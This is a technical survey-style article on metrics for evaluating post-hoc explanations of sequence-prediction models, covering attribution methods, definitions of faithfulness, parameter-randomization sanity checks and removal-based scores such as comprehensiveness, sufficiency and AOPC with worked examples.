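# Evaluation metrics for post-hoc explanations of sequence-prediction models

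## Sequence models, their explanations and the properties scored

A sequence-prediction model makes a prediction from an ordered input, such as the words of a sentence, the logged steps of an insurance claim or the readings of a sensor. Most such models are now neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable weights, from which people cannot read the reason for any one output. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to account for a trained model's prediction. Either a separate procedure computes the explanation or the model itself writes it on request. The most common kind gives each element of the input a number for its importance to the prediction, and a procedure that computes these numbers is called an attribution method.

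A post-hoc explanation can look reasonable to people, a quality researchers call plausibility, and still misdescribe what the model does. Correctness, or faithfulness, is how accurately the explanation reflects the model. Suppose a model rates a film review as negative and the explanation puts nearly all the weight on the word "the". Either the model has learned something odd and the explanation is accurate, or the model is fine and the explanation method has failed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, that a person looking at the result cannot tell which. They also cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when an explanation comes with it, often without examining the explanation. Researchers have therefore devised metrics, scores that a computer can calculate for particular properties of an explanation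 without human judgement.

### Three kinds of prediction

The output can be a label for the whole sequence, the next element, or a continuation that the model generates element by element.

| Prediction | Text | Business event log | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label for the whole sequence | Whether a film review is positive | Whether an insurance claim will miss its deadline | Whether a heart recording shows an irregular rhythm |
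| The next element | The next word of a sentence | The next step in the claim | Electricity demand in the next hour |
| A generated continuation | The answer to a question | All the steps until the claim closes | Demand over the coming week |

Event logs are probably the least familiar of these. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, define an event as one occurrence of an activity (say, "request documents") in one run of a process. A trace is the sequence of events in that run, and a log is a collection of traces. Predictive process monitoring trains a model on past traces to forecast how unfinished ones will go. The traces in their experiments have up to 1,800 events, with up to 400 types of event.

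Event-log models often predict a number instead of a category. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (Galanti, Coma-Puig and colleagues, 2020), for example, explains predictions of the time remaining in a case. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Predictive Process Monitoring* (2023), a literature review, sorts the field's tasks into predicting next events, outcomes, time-related measures and other measures such as cost. For an attribution method, explaining a number is much the same as explaining a label, since both have one input and one output. Next-element prediction is similar, because the model in effect picks a label from its vocabulary. Generated continuations are harder to explain, for reasons given below.

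### How attribution methods assign scores

Let the input be $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and let $S(x)$ be the model's score for the outcome being explained, such as its probability for the label "negative". An attribution method returns $d$ numbers, one per element. This usually takes an extra step, because a neural network first turns each word or event into a list of numbers, its embedding, and many methods score every number in that list. These scores must then be combined into one per element. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a toolkit for explaining text generators, calls this step "fundamental but often overlooked".

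Occlusion removes one element, or overwrites it with a neutral value such as zero, and takes the fall in the score, $S(x) - S(x_{[x_i=0]})$, as that element's importance. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct sentiment label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the model did better without them. Erasing "revelatory" from "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" moved the model towards the correct label of negative sentiment.

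The gradient of the score with respect to $x_i$ measures how fast the score would change if that element changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the gradients for all elements, whereas occlusion needs a separate run for each. However, the gradient only reflects how the score behaves very close to the current input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so it attributes none of the output to $x$, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

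Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the element's value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model that forecasts capital as 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. The gradients are 1.05 for A and 10 for B. If the investor has put 1,000 into A and 10 into B, gradient times input assigns 1,050 to A and 100 to B, reversing the ranking given by the gradients. Gradient times input still gives zero on the flat stretch of the one-variable network.

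Integrated gradients repairs that. It starts from a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as all-zero embeddings, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable network, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives the input its full credit of 1. The scores always add up to $S(x) - S(x')$. The literature calls this property "completeness", but it is much narrower than the completeness of an explanation.

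Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network as "relevance". Each unit distributes its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer except for what the network's constant terms absorb. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended LRP to LSTMs, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory along. An LSTM multiplies signals by "gates" that let more or less of them through, and the original rule did not cover this multiplication. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) describes a version in which the gate receives no relevance.

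LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the model's outputs. It generates many variants of the input (for text, usually the same sentence with random words removed), runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Words with large coefficients count as important. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) highlights the uncertainty in this process.

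SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the elements of the input. An element's value is the average change in the score when it joins a set of other elements:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A} \frac{|A|!\,(d-|A|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big]$$

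The sum runs over every set $A$ that leaves out element $i$, and $v(A)$ is the model's average score when only the elements in $A$ are present and filler replaces the rest. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the elements in which exactly the members of $A$ come before $i$. A 20-word sentence has about a million subsets, so practical versions estimate the sum from a sample.

Yaacov and colleagues say that LIME and SHAP are the methods most often applied to event-log models, but they consider both poorly suited because neither accounts for the temporal structure of a log.

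These methods overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearity is the rectifier, a function that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. On such a network, agreement between the two is no evidence that either is right. (An LSTM has other nonlinearities, so the proof does not cover it.)

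Disagreement between explanations is also hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because the first number is the smaller one at every point on the straight line between the baseline and the input. The Shapley value gives each number half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed from their baseline values. Both calculations are sound, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other seems somewhat subjective. This is a problem for scoring explanations against a single right answer, and researchers dispute what correctness means.

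### Explanations in other forms

Dembinsky and colleagues classify explanations into five types, including attributions and surrogates. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a decision tree or a short list of rules, fitted to imitate the complex model either overall or near one input. The types overlap. For example, LIME's linear model is a surrogate near one input, and its coefficients serve as attributions.

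A counterfactual explanation is an input changed as little as possible to get a different prediction. Li and colleagues did something similar when they trained a program to find the fewest words whose removal flips a sentiment label. With sequences of real events, a small edit can easily produce an impossible history. Yaacov and colleagues give the example of a patient whose multi-organ failure causes a cardiac arrest, which causes death. Deleting the cardiac arrest from the record but leaving the organ failure may flip the model's prediction, but the organ failure would have caused the arrest anyway.

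Written explanations are reasons in ordinary language. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explainable language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe models that write a justification alongside an answer, and they warn that a convincing explanation may omit what happened inside the model. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude sentences that a template builds from attribution scores, because they think one should evaluate the scores themselves in that case.

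### What sequences change

Researchers developed much of this machinery for images and tables, and sequences strain it in several ways.

The order of a sequence can affect a model's prediction. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts from a patient's sequence of tests and medications whether a hospital stay will last three days or more. For one patient, the model predicted a shorter stay, but shuffling the same entries often changed the prediction to a longer one. An attribution method that keeps every element in its place cannot separate the effect of an element from the effect of its position.

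They also give a toy example in which a hat is worth 3 and a pair of gloves is worth 2, but only if they come after a bag. The sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove is worth nothing, even if some items are removed, so every Shapley value is zero. Their own method, OrdShap, also averages over rearrangements, so it gives credit to the hats and the bag but still none to the gloves. The Shapley values are not really mistaken, because they measure only the effect of each item's presence in the given order, and here no item has any effect. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) takes a related approach and treats an element and its position as two separate features.

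Removing an element from a sequence is more complicated than removing a feature from a table. Deleting the third word of a sentence moves every later word one place forward, so the change in the output reflects both the missing word and the shift of the others. Overwriting the word with a filler keeps the positions, but may produce an input unlike any in the model's training data. In event logs, changing one event may also change what could have followed. Yaacov and colleagues therefore draw replacement traces from a simulator of the process, so that they compare the original only with traces the process could have produced. The simulator's accuracy limits the quality of their explanations.

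Input lengths also vary. Removing five elements deletes most of an eight-word review but less than 0.3% of a 1,800-event trace, so a metric that removes a fixed number of elements gives scores that are not comparable across inputs of different lengths. A metric that removes a fixed share is hard to apply to very short inputs, where 10% may be less than one word.

The largest difference concerns generators. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token is a separate prediction with its own explanation. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting ambiguity. Once a model has written "Le chien est" ("the dog is"), those words are inputs to its prediction of "noir" ("black"), so an explanation of why "noir" came next should credit them. But the model also generated those words, so crediting them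 doesn't help someone who wants to know what in the prompt led to the sentence. The same attribution method gives different scores for the two questions, and published work often doesn't state which one is meant.

Methods differ in how they attribute generated output to the prompt. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) produces one explanation for the whole output by summing the log-probabilities of all the generated tokens and attributing the sum to the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that linking each generated token directly to the prompt ignores the influence of one generated token on the next. They build a graph of which tokens influenced which, add up the contributions along its paths, and report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) likewise separates a token's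 direct effect on the final prediction from its effect through intermediate tokens. It tests attributions by perturbing the tokens they rank and measuring the change in the prediction. The result of such a test depends partly on whether the experimenter lets the intermediate tokens change too.

### The properties that metrics score

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) drew twelve desirable properties of explanations from earlier work. They called the list Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". The five below concern the content of an explanation. The right-hand column gives the nearest heading in VXAI, a later scheme by Dembinsky and colleagues.

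| Co-12 property | Meaning | Heading in VXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (faithfulness) | How truly the explanation reflects what the model does | Fidelity |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | Fidelity |
| Consistency | Whether the same input and the same model behaviour always get the same explanation | Consistency |
| Continuity (robustness) | Whether small input changes that leave the prediction nearly unchanged also leave the explanation nearly unchanged | Continuity |
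| Contrastivity | Whether the explanation tells one outcome apart from another | Mainly plausibility |

The other seven are covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence and controllability. They use "coherence" to mean plausibility and insist on measuring it separately from correctness. Most familiar metrics for attributions work by removing input elements, including comprehensiveness, which removes the top-ranked elements, and sufficiency, which removes all the others.

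Nauta and colleagues also surveyed how researchers evaluated explanations in 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, published at twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers (33%) offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. A quantitative evaluation appeared in 58%, and 22% included a study with users, of which fewer than a quarter involved experts in the field of application. Papers that measured any of the twelve properties mostly measured one or two, and those that measured only one often chose coherence. So even the quantitative work often tested whether explanations matched human expectations, which does not show whether they matched the model. These figures are now dated, and the share of papers with a quantitative evaluation was already rising slightly within the period.

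VXAI, the more recent survey, is by Dembinsky and colleagues. They gathered 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups under seven headings: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Parsimony includes compactness and covariate complexity. VXAI adds coverage (whether the method yields an explanation for every case) and efficiency. It drops composition, confidence and controllability, largely because they concern how someone presents an explanation or what information accompanies it. Of the 41 groups, 18 directly concern fidelity and only two concern consistency. Only two of the groups have a published use on written explanations.

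The merger of correctness and completeness under fidelity is the change that matters most for reading the literature. The two properties are distinct in principle. A heatmap that marks only one of several relevant features is correct but incomplete, while one that marks all of them along with irrelevant ones is complete but partly incorrect. *Categorization Scheme*, a web page from DFKI, the German research centre behind VXAI, justifies the merger by arguing that the two are too interwoven in practice to evaluate in isolation. That may be true of many existing metrics, but the two failures mislead users in different ways, and a single fidelity score does not show which has occurred.

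DFKI's treatment of contrastivity is less convincing. It puts contrastivity under plausibility because people expect explanations of different things to differ. But a method that gives the same explanation for "positive" and "negative" has failed to pick up something about the model, whatever people expect. VXAI is inconsistent on this point. Its output contrastivity metrics are under plausibility, but its fidelity metrics include a test that retrains the model on random labels and checks that the explanations change, which Nauta and colleagues count as a test of contrastivity.

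No property on any of these lists is enough by itself. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that an explanation highlighting the entire input is complete, and that one naming the same concept for every input is perfectly consistent and continuous, and also very short. A user learns nothing about the model from either explanation.

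## Correctness: does the explanation reflect the model?

An explanation can be correct even if it looks wrong to people, and even if the prediction it explains is wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues give a case where an explanation looks wrong and is probably correct. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and it labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data suggest why. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone judging the explanation by its looks would reject it, and would then miss a serious fault in the model. (I say "probably" because the word counts only establish that the model could profit from the shortcut. Deleting the word and running the model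 again would be a more direct check.)

Neural networks also take shortcuts. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a widely used neural network for text, to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. When they blanked out the questions, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, although each question had four options. A correct explanation of many of those answers would give the question little weight, but a person marking the important words would include it. Ju and colleagues conclude that human annotations cannot serve as an answer key for attributions. Resemblance to the annotations is still informative, because most attribution methods don't use them, so scores that resemble them probably reflect something in the model, but a mismatch is not evidence against the scores.

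An explanation's correctness is also independent of the model's accuracy. Developers often most want a correct explanation when the model's prediction is wrong. Nauta and colleagues collect several warnings that checking whether explanations look reasonable partly measures the model's quality, so the same explanation method can seem better simply because the model is better trained.

### Jacovi and Goldberg's argument

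Later work on correctness often cites *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). They define faithfulness, reject human judgement as a test of it, and call on researchers to measure it as a matter of degree.

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. A program trained on human-written explanations may produce very plausible text with no guarantee that it is faithful. They imagine a judge who relies on such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

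Correctness is difficult to assess because nobody has defined a model's "reasoning process". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) adds that it is often unclear what an explanation asserts. Suppose a review contains "awful" and "dreadful", either of which is enough for a negative prediction, and the explanation highlights only "awful". The explanation is correct if the highlight means that "awful" is enough, but incorrect if it means that the prediction depends on "awful", because the prediction would stay the same without that word. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that these measures all require an explanation to match the model's behaviour, and that the more specific requirements have to depend on the explanation's intended use.

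When American lenders refuse credit, for example, they must send a notice stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by taking the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, then dividing it among the factors in the application. This gives "principal reasons" a definite meaning, but the reasons then depend on which reference profile is chosen.

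In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) themselves soon criticised the definition, calling the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They consider models in which one component selects some words and another predicts from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could make the decision and encode it in its choice of words, for example by selecting words near the start for "positive" and near the end for "negative". To test for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For one system, the classifier matched the model's decision on 69% of film reviews, where chance was 50%. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern,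 but the definition doesn't rule that out.

**Human judgement.** Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also reject measuring faithfulness against human-provided answers, which reflect what the model should do, or by users' success at a task. To show the problem with task success, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

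The punctuation example is convincing, but the premise about understanding is too strong. A person can know one fact about a model, such as a misleading cue planted in its training data, without understanding the rest. People can also use an explanation to predict the model's output without rating the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list this among the existing tests. Researchers call success at this task simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model.

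Simulation is an imperfect test of correctness. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation that no person could use, so a failed simulation may only reflect the reader's limits. A simulation may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models standing in for human readers can ignore the explanation and rely on what they already know about the task. At a minimum, a simulation test needs a comparison run without explanations.

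Researchers have no agreed definition of faithfulness, so they test for properties they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions, without necessarily endorsing them.

| Assumption | Test that relies on it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | The method should explain both models alike | Different calculations can give the same outputs |
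| On similar inputs, a model decides similarly if and only if its reasoning is similar | Similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations | As Ju and colleagues note, even random reasoning gives the same label half the time when there are two labels |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently | Erasing the top-ranked parts should change the prediction | "Not" and "good" do not contribute independently to "not good" |

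**Degrees of faithfulness.** An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg argue, by the pigeonhole principle, that it must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Since a counterexample always exists, they consider it unproductive to keep proving that individual methods are not perfectly faithful. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but useless for question answering.

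I think the pigeonhole step proves less than this. If there are more ways of reasoning than possible explanations, some ways of reasoning must share an explanation, so that explanation leaves something out. But an incomplete explanation can still be true. "Removing this word lowers the score by 2" may be exactly right for many different models. The argument shows that short explanations are incomplete, and showing that they are incorrect requires a further premise. It still makes sense to grade correctness by degree, because attribution methods do make errors of varying size. However, this requires a scale, which Jacovi and Goldberg left as a challenge to the field, and two measures that produce opposite rankings cannot both provide it.

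### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) comes from Guide Labs, which trains language models designed to be interpretable. It defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a particular model, a stated family of interventions (such as replacing a word with a mask symbol) and a tolerance $\xi$. The attribution must meet two conditions.

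The first is agreement. Let $\ell_y$ be the model's raw score for output $y$, before conversion to a probability. Let $\Delta \ell_y$ be the change in that score when someone carries out the intervention, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ the change predicted from the attribution alone. Agreement requires

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi.$$

If the attribution gives "awful" a contribution of 2.0 and masking the word lowers the score by 1.7, the error is 0.3. The attribution passes on this intervention if the tolerance is at least 0.3.

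The second is validity, which requires that training prepared the model for inputs of that kind. A model that was not trained on mask symbols has to extrapolate when given one, and its response may have little to do with the role of the missing word. The definition also covers interventions on a model's internal variables, which are valid if they keep those variables within the range of values seen in practice.

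Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to classify the failures of post-hoc methods. Gradients violate agreement because they measure the effect of a tiny change, while users usually care about the effect of removal. SHAP and occlusion violate validity when their filler values are unlike the training data. Written reasoning violates agreement because nothing in training ties the text to the model's computation. These violations are best read as the absence of a guarantee, since gradients may still predict the effects of removal well on a particular model, and one can measure whether they do.

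*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, lists two looser measures of agreement between attribution scores and observed effects: their correlation and their average absolute difference. Doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged but could greatly increase the absolute difference.

The definition is a clear improvement on "reflects the reasoning process", but its value depends heavily on the tolerance and the interventions chosen. With a large enough tolerance, every attribution passes. Madsen and colleagues define a word's attribution as the change in the score when a mask replaces that word, so for single-word masks the prediction and the observation are the same number and always agree. The condition only tests the attribution under other interventions, such as masking two words together. Ju and colleagues argue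 more broadly that removing words and measuring the change is itself an attribution method, so a test that does this measures how similar two methods are. Checking that the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline has a similar problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to satisfy that equation pass trivially.

Validity is an odd part of a definition of correctness, because an attribution could accurately describe a model's response even to a strange input. The condition concerns which interventions are worth studying. It also rules out many existing models unless someone fine-tunes them on masked text, and then the explanation describes the fine-tuned model, not the original. Guide Labs's own model, Steerling-8B, was trained on masked text, so it meets the condition by design.

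Madsen and colleagues recognise that agreement and validity are not enough to make a model interpretable, and their stricter definition of "inherent interpretability" adds three conditions. First, the variables credited with an output must be part of the computation that produces it. Second, any verbal description of those variables must be accurate. If an internal variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the label could mislead readers even when the numbers correctly predict the effect of every intervention. Third, the variables must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, which is a matter of completeness.

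### The parameter randomization check

A much older test asks for far less. A model's learned weights determine what it does, so an explanation of the model should depend on them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a procedure:

1. Compute the explanation of a prediction by the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the explanation again for the same input.
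3. Continue down the network, one layer or block at a time, until every weight is random. (A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.)
4. Measure how similar each new explanation is to the original, for example by the correlation between their rankings of the input elements.

If randomizing the model's weights barely changes the explanation, the method is insensitive to what the model learned. On image classifiers, plain gradients changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced explanations that did not change. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model.

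With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird in the picture was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the network. The rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. Both methods multiply by the input, so the outline of the image persists whatever the weights are.

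Passing the check is far from enough to show that an explanation reflects the model. A procedure that converted the model's weights into arbitrary numbers would pass easily but explain nothing. Adebayo and colleagues intended the check to rule out methods for certain tasks.

A correct method does seem to need sensitivity to the weights, but failing this check is weaker evidence against a method than it first appears. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts the principle but argues that methods can fail for other reasons, including preprocessing that discards meaningful signs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. Its experiments used images containing several objects, with one model trained to recognise the shape and another the digit, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. When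 an image contains a single object, almost any model's explanation will highlight it, so similar explanations may be correct for both the trained and the random model.

#### Results on text and time series

The results from images do not fully carry over to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the procedure on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences. As soon as they randomized the top layer, the median similarity between the new and original integrated-gradients explanations fell to near zero. They attribute this to summing the many scores for a word's embedding into one, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. Embeddings also lack the outlines that can persist in explanations of images. The evidence is thin, since they examined about ten sentences.

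Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found a more worrying result using four datasets and four networks. For each text, they took the quarter of words that a method ranked highest and measured the overlap between models, as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. They compared the trained model with a second one trained from a different random start, and with an "untrained" one whose top layers had random weights. The averages over all 16 combinations were as follows.

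| Method | Overlap with the second trained model | Overlap with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two quarters chosen at random would overlap by about 14%. So the gradient methods picked out much the same words whether or not the top of the network had learned anything, while SHAP mostly did not. (SHAP's average hides one combination with an overlap of 85%.)

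This seems to contradict what Kokhlikyan and colleagues found for integrated gradients. One possible reason is that Zafar and colleagues never randomized the lower layers, which had learned a good deal about language and may give more weight to the same words whatever the top layer is. That cannot fully explain the difference, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues saw the explanations change after randomizing only the top. I suspect the signs matter more. Zafar and colleagues combined each word's scores by taking the length of the vector, which discards the signs, and Adebayo and colleagues had already found that the verdict on integrated gradients depends on whether the signs are kept.

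They also count it as a failure that explanations of the untrained model did better than random at finding words whose removal changes that model's prediction. I disagree, because an untrained network still computes something, and a correct method should be able to explain it. The finding is a good reason to compare removal scores with those from an untrained model, as they recommend, but it does not show that the explanations are wrong.

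Follow-up work suggests that the unit of explanation affects the result. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences with SHAP and found, for BERT on film reviews, no overlap between the top quarter of sentences for the trained and untrained models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two pairs of sentences chosen at random from a ten-sentence review have no sentence in common 62% of the time. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports word overlaps between trained and untrained models of 12% to 28% for its new method and 16% to 27% for a baseline, so the check barely distinguishes the two methods.

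For time series, *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) turns the check into a single score:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{X}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\text{SSIM}\big(M(X),\,M_i(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the original explanation of input $X$, and $M_i(X)$ is the explanation after randomization has reached layer $i$ of $L$. SSIM is a structural similarity measure from image processing, and the outer sum runs over $N$ inputs. A higher score means the explanations changed more. The paper warns against comparing methods by this score alone because it depends on the data. Averaging over layers also hides which layers the explanation is sensitive to, and the score keeps rising with further change even after the explanation has changed enough to rule out insensitivity.

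### Why the tests are indirect

Anyone with a trained model's weights can read every number it computes, but there is no short, true account of those numbers to check an explanation against. Researchers therefore work out what should happen if the explanation is correct, intervene on the input or the model's internal state, and compare the result with what they expected.

Tests that don't intervene on a model can miss errors in an explanation of how it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a technique that describes a model's internal state in words and checks the description by having a second network reconstruct the state from it. A description can allow a good reconstruction and still be wrong about how the state affects the output. Altering the state and observing the output tests that effect directly. But an intervention only tests the consequences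 that someone thought to check, and two different mechanisms can respond to it in the same way.

Researchers can instead test an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know, such as a white-box network with weights set by hand. They can then check the explanations against those workings. However, such networks are usually small and simple, and a method that explains them correctly may still fail on a large network that learned its own solution.

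## Scoring an explanation by removing parts of the sequence

To test attributions, researchers mostly intervene by removing parts of the input. If an attribution method has found the elements that matter to a prediction, removing them should change the prediction a lot, and removing the others should change it little. The usual procedure turns this expectation into a score:

1. Rank the elements of the input by their attribution scores.
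2. Remove the top-ranked elements, or keep only those and remove the rest.
3. Run the model again on what is left and record how far the probability of its original prediction has fallen.
4. Repeat with different numbers of elements and average the falls, then average over many inputs.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

The standard definitions come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let $S(x)$ be the probability of the model's original prediction, $r$ the top-ranked elements, and $x \setminus r$ the input without them. Then

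$$\text{comprehensiveness} = S(x) - S(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = S(x) - S(r).$$

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.90 to a review being negative. The probability is 0.30 without the three top-ranked words and 0.85 with only those three words. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The explanation does well on both metrics, since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

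Both scores depend on how many elements count as top-ranked. One option in ERASER is to take as many as the human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The other is to use several cut-offs and average the results. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, write this version as

$$\text{COMP} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B}\big[S(x) - S(x \setminus r_{q})\big], \qquad \text{SUFF} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B}\big[S(x) - S(r_{q})\big],$$

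where $r_q$ is the top $q$ per cent of the elements and $B = \{1, 5, 10, 20, 50\}$. (The formula in ERASER has an additional term for a cut-off of zero and divides by six. Since removing nothing changes nothing, its comprehensiveness is five-sixths of the value given here.)

ERASER calls these averages the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. In the version used by Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, the elements disappear one at a time until none remain:

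$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big[S(x) - S(x \setminus r_{1:i})\big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of elements and $r_{1:i}$ contains the first $i$ in the chosen order. Removing the most important elements first gives comprehensiveness, while removing the least important first gives sufficiency, because the top-ranked elements then remain longest. The two versions of AOPC are not comparable, since one stops after removing half the input and the other removes all of it.

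### A worked example

Edin and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a model simple enough to check by hand:

$$f(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

Every input is 1, so the output is 1.0. Removing an input means setting it to 0. The model is linear, so the correct attributions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4.

| Inputs removed | Most important first | Output | Drop | Least important first | Output | Drop |
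|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_4$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | $x_3$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | then $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.7 | then $x_1$ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | then $x_1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | then $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | then $x_3$ | 0.0 | 1.0 | then $x_4$ | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | | | **0.75** | | | **0.50** |

Comprehensiveness is 0.75 and sufficiency is 0.50, not close to the 1 and 0 that a reader might expect, even though the attributions are exactly right. No other order would do better on this model. The worst order has a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and random orders average 0.625, so the range is narrow. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the best and worst values possible for the model and input.

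The scores also don't depend on the size of the attributions. An explanation that gave the four inputs 2, 3, 1 and 100 would rank them in the same order and so get the same 0.75 and 0.50, although it would grossly overstate the role of $x_4$.

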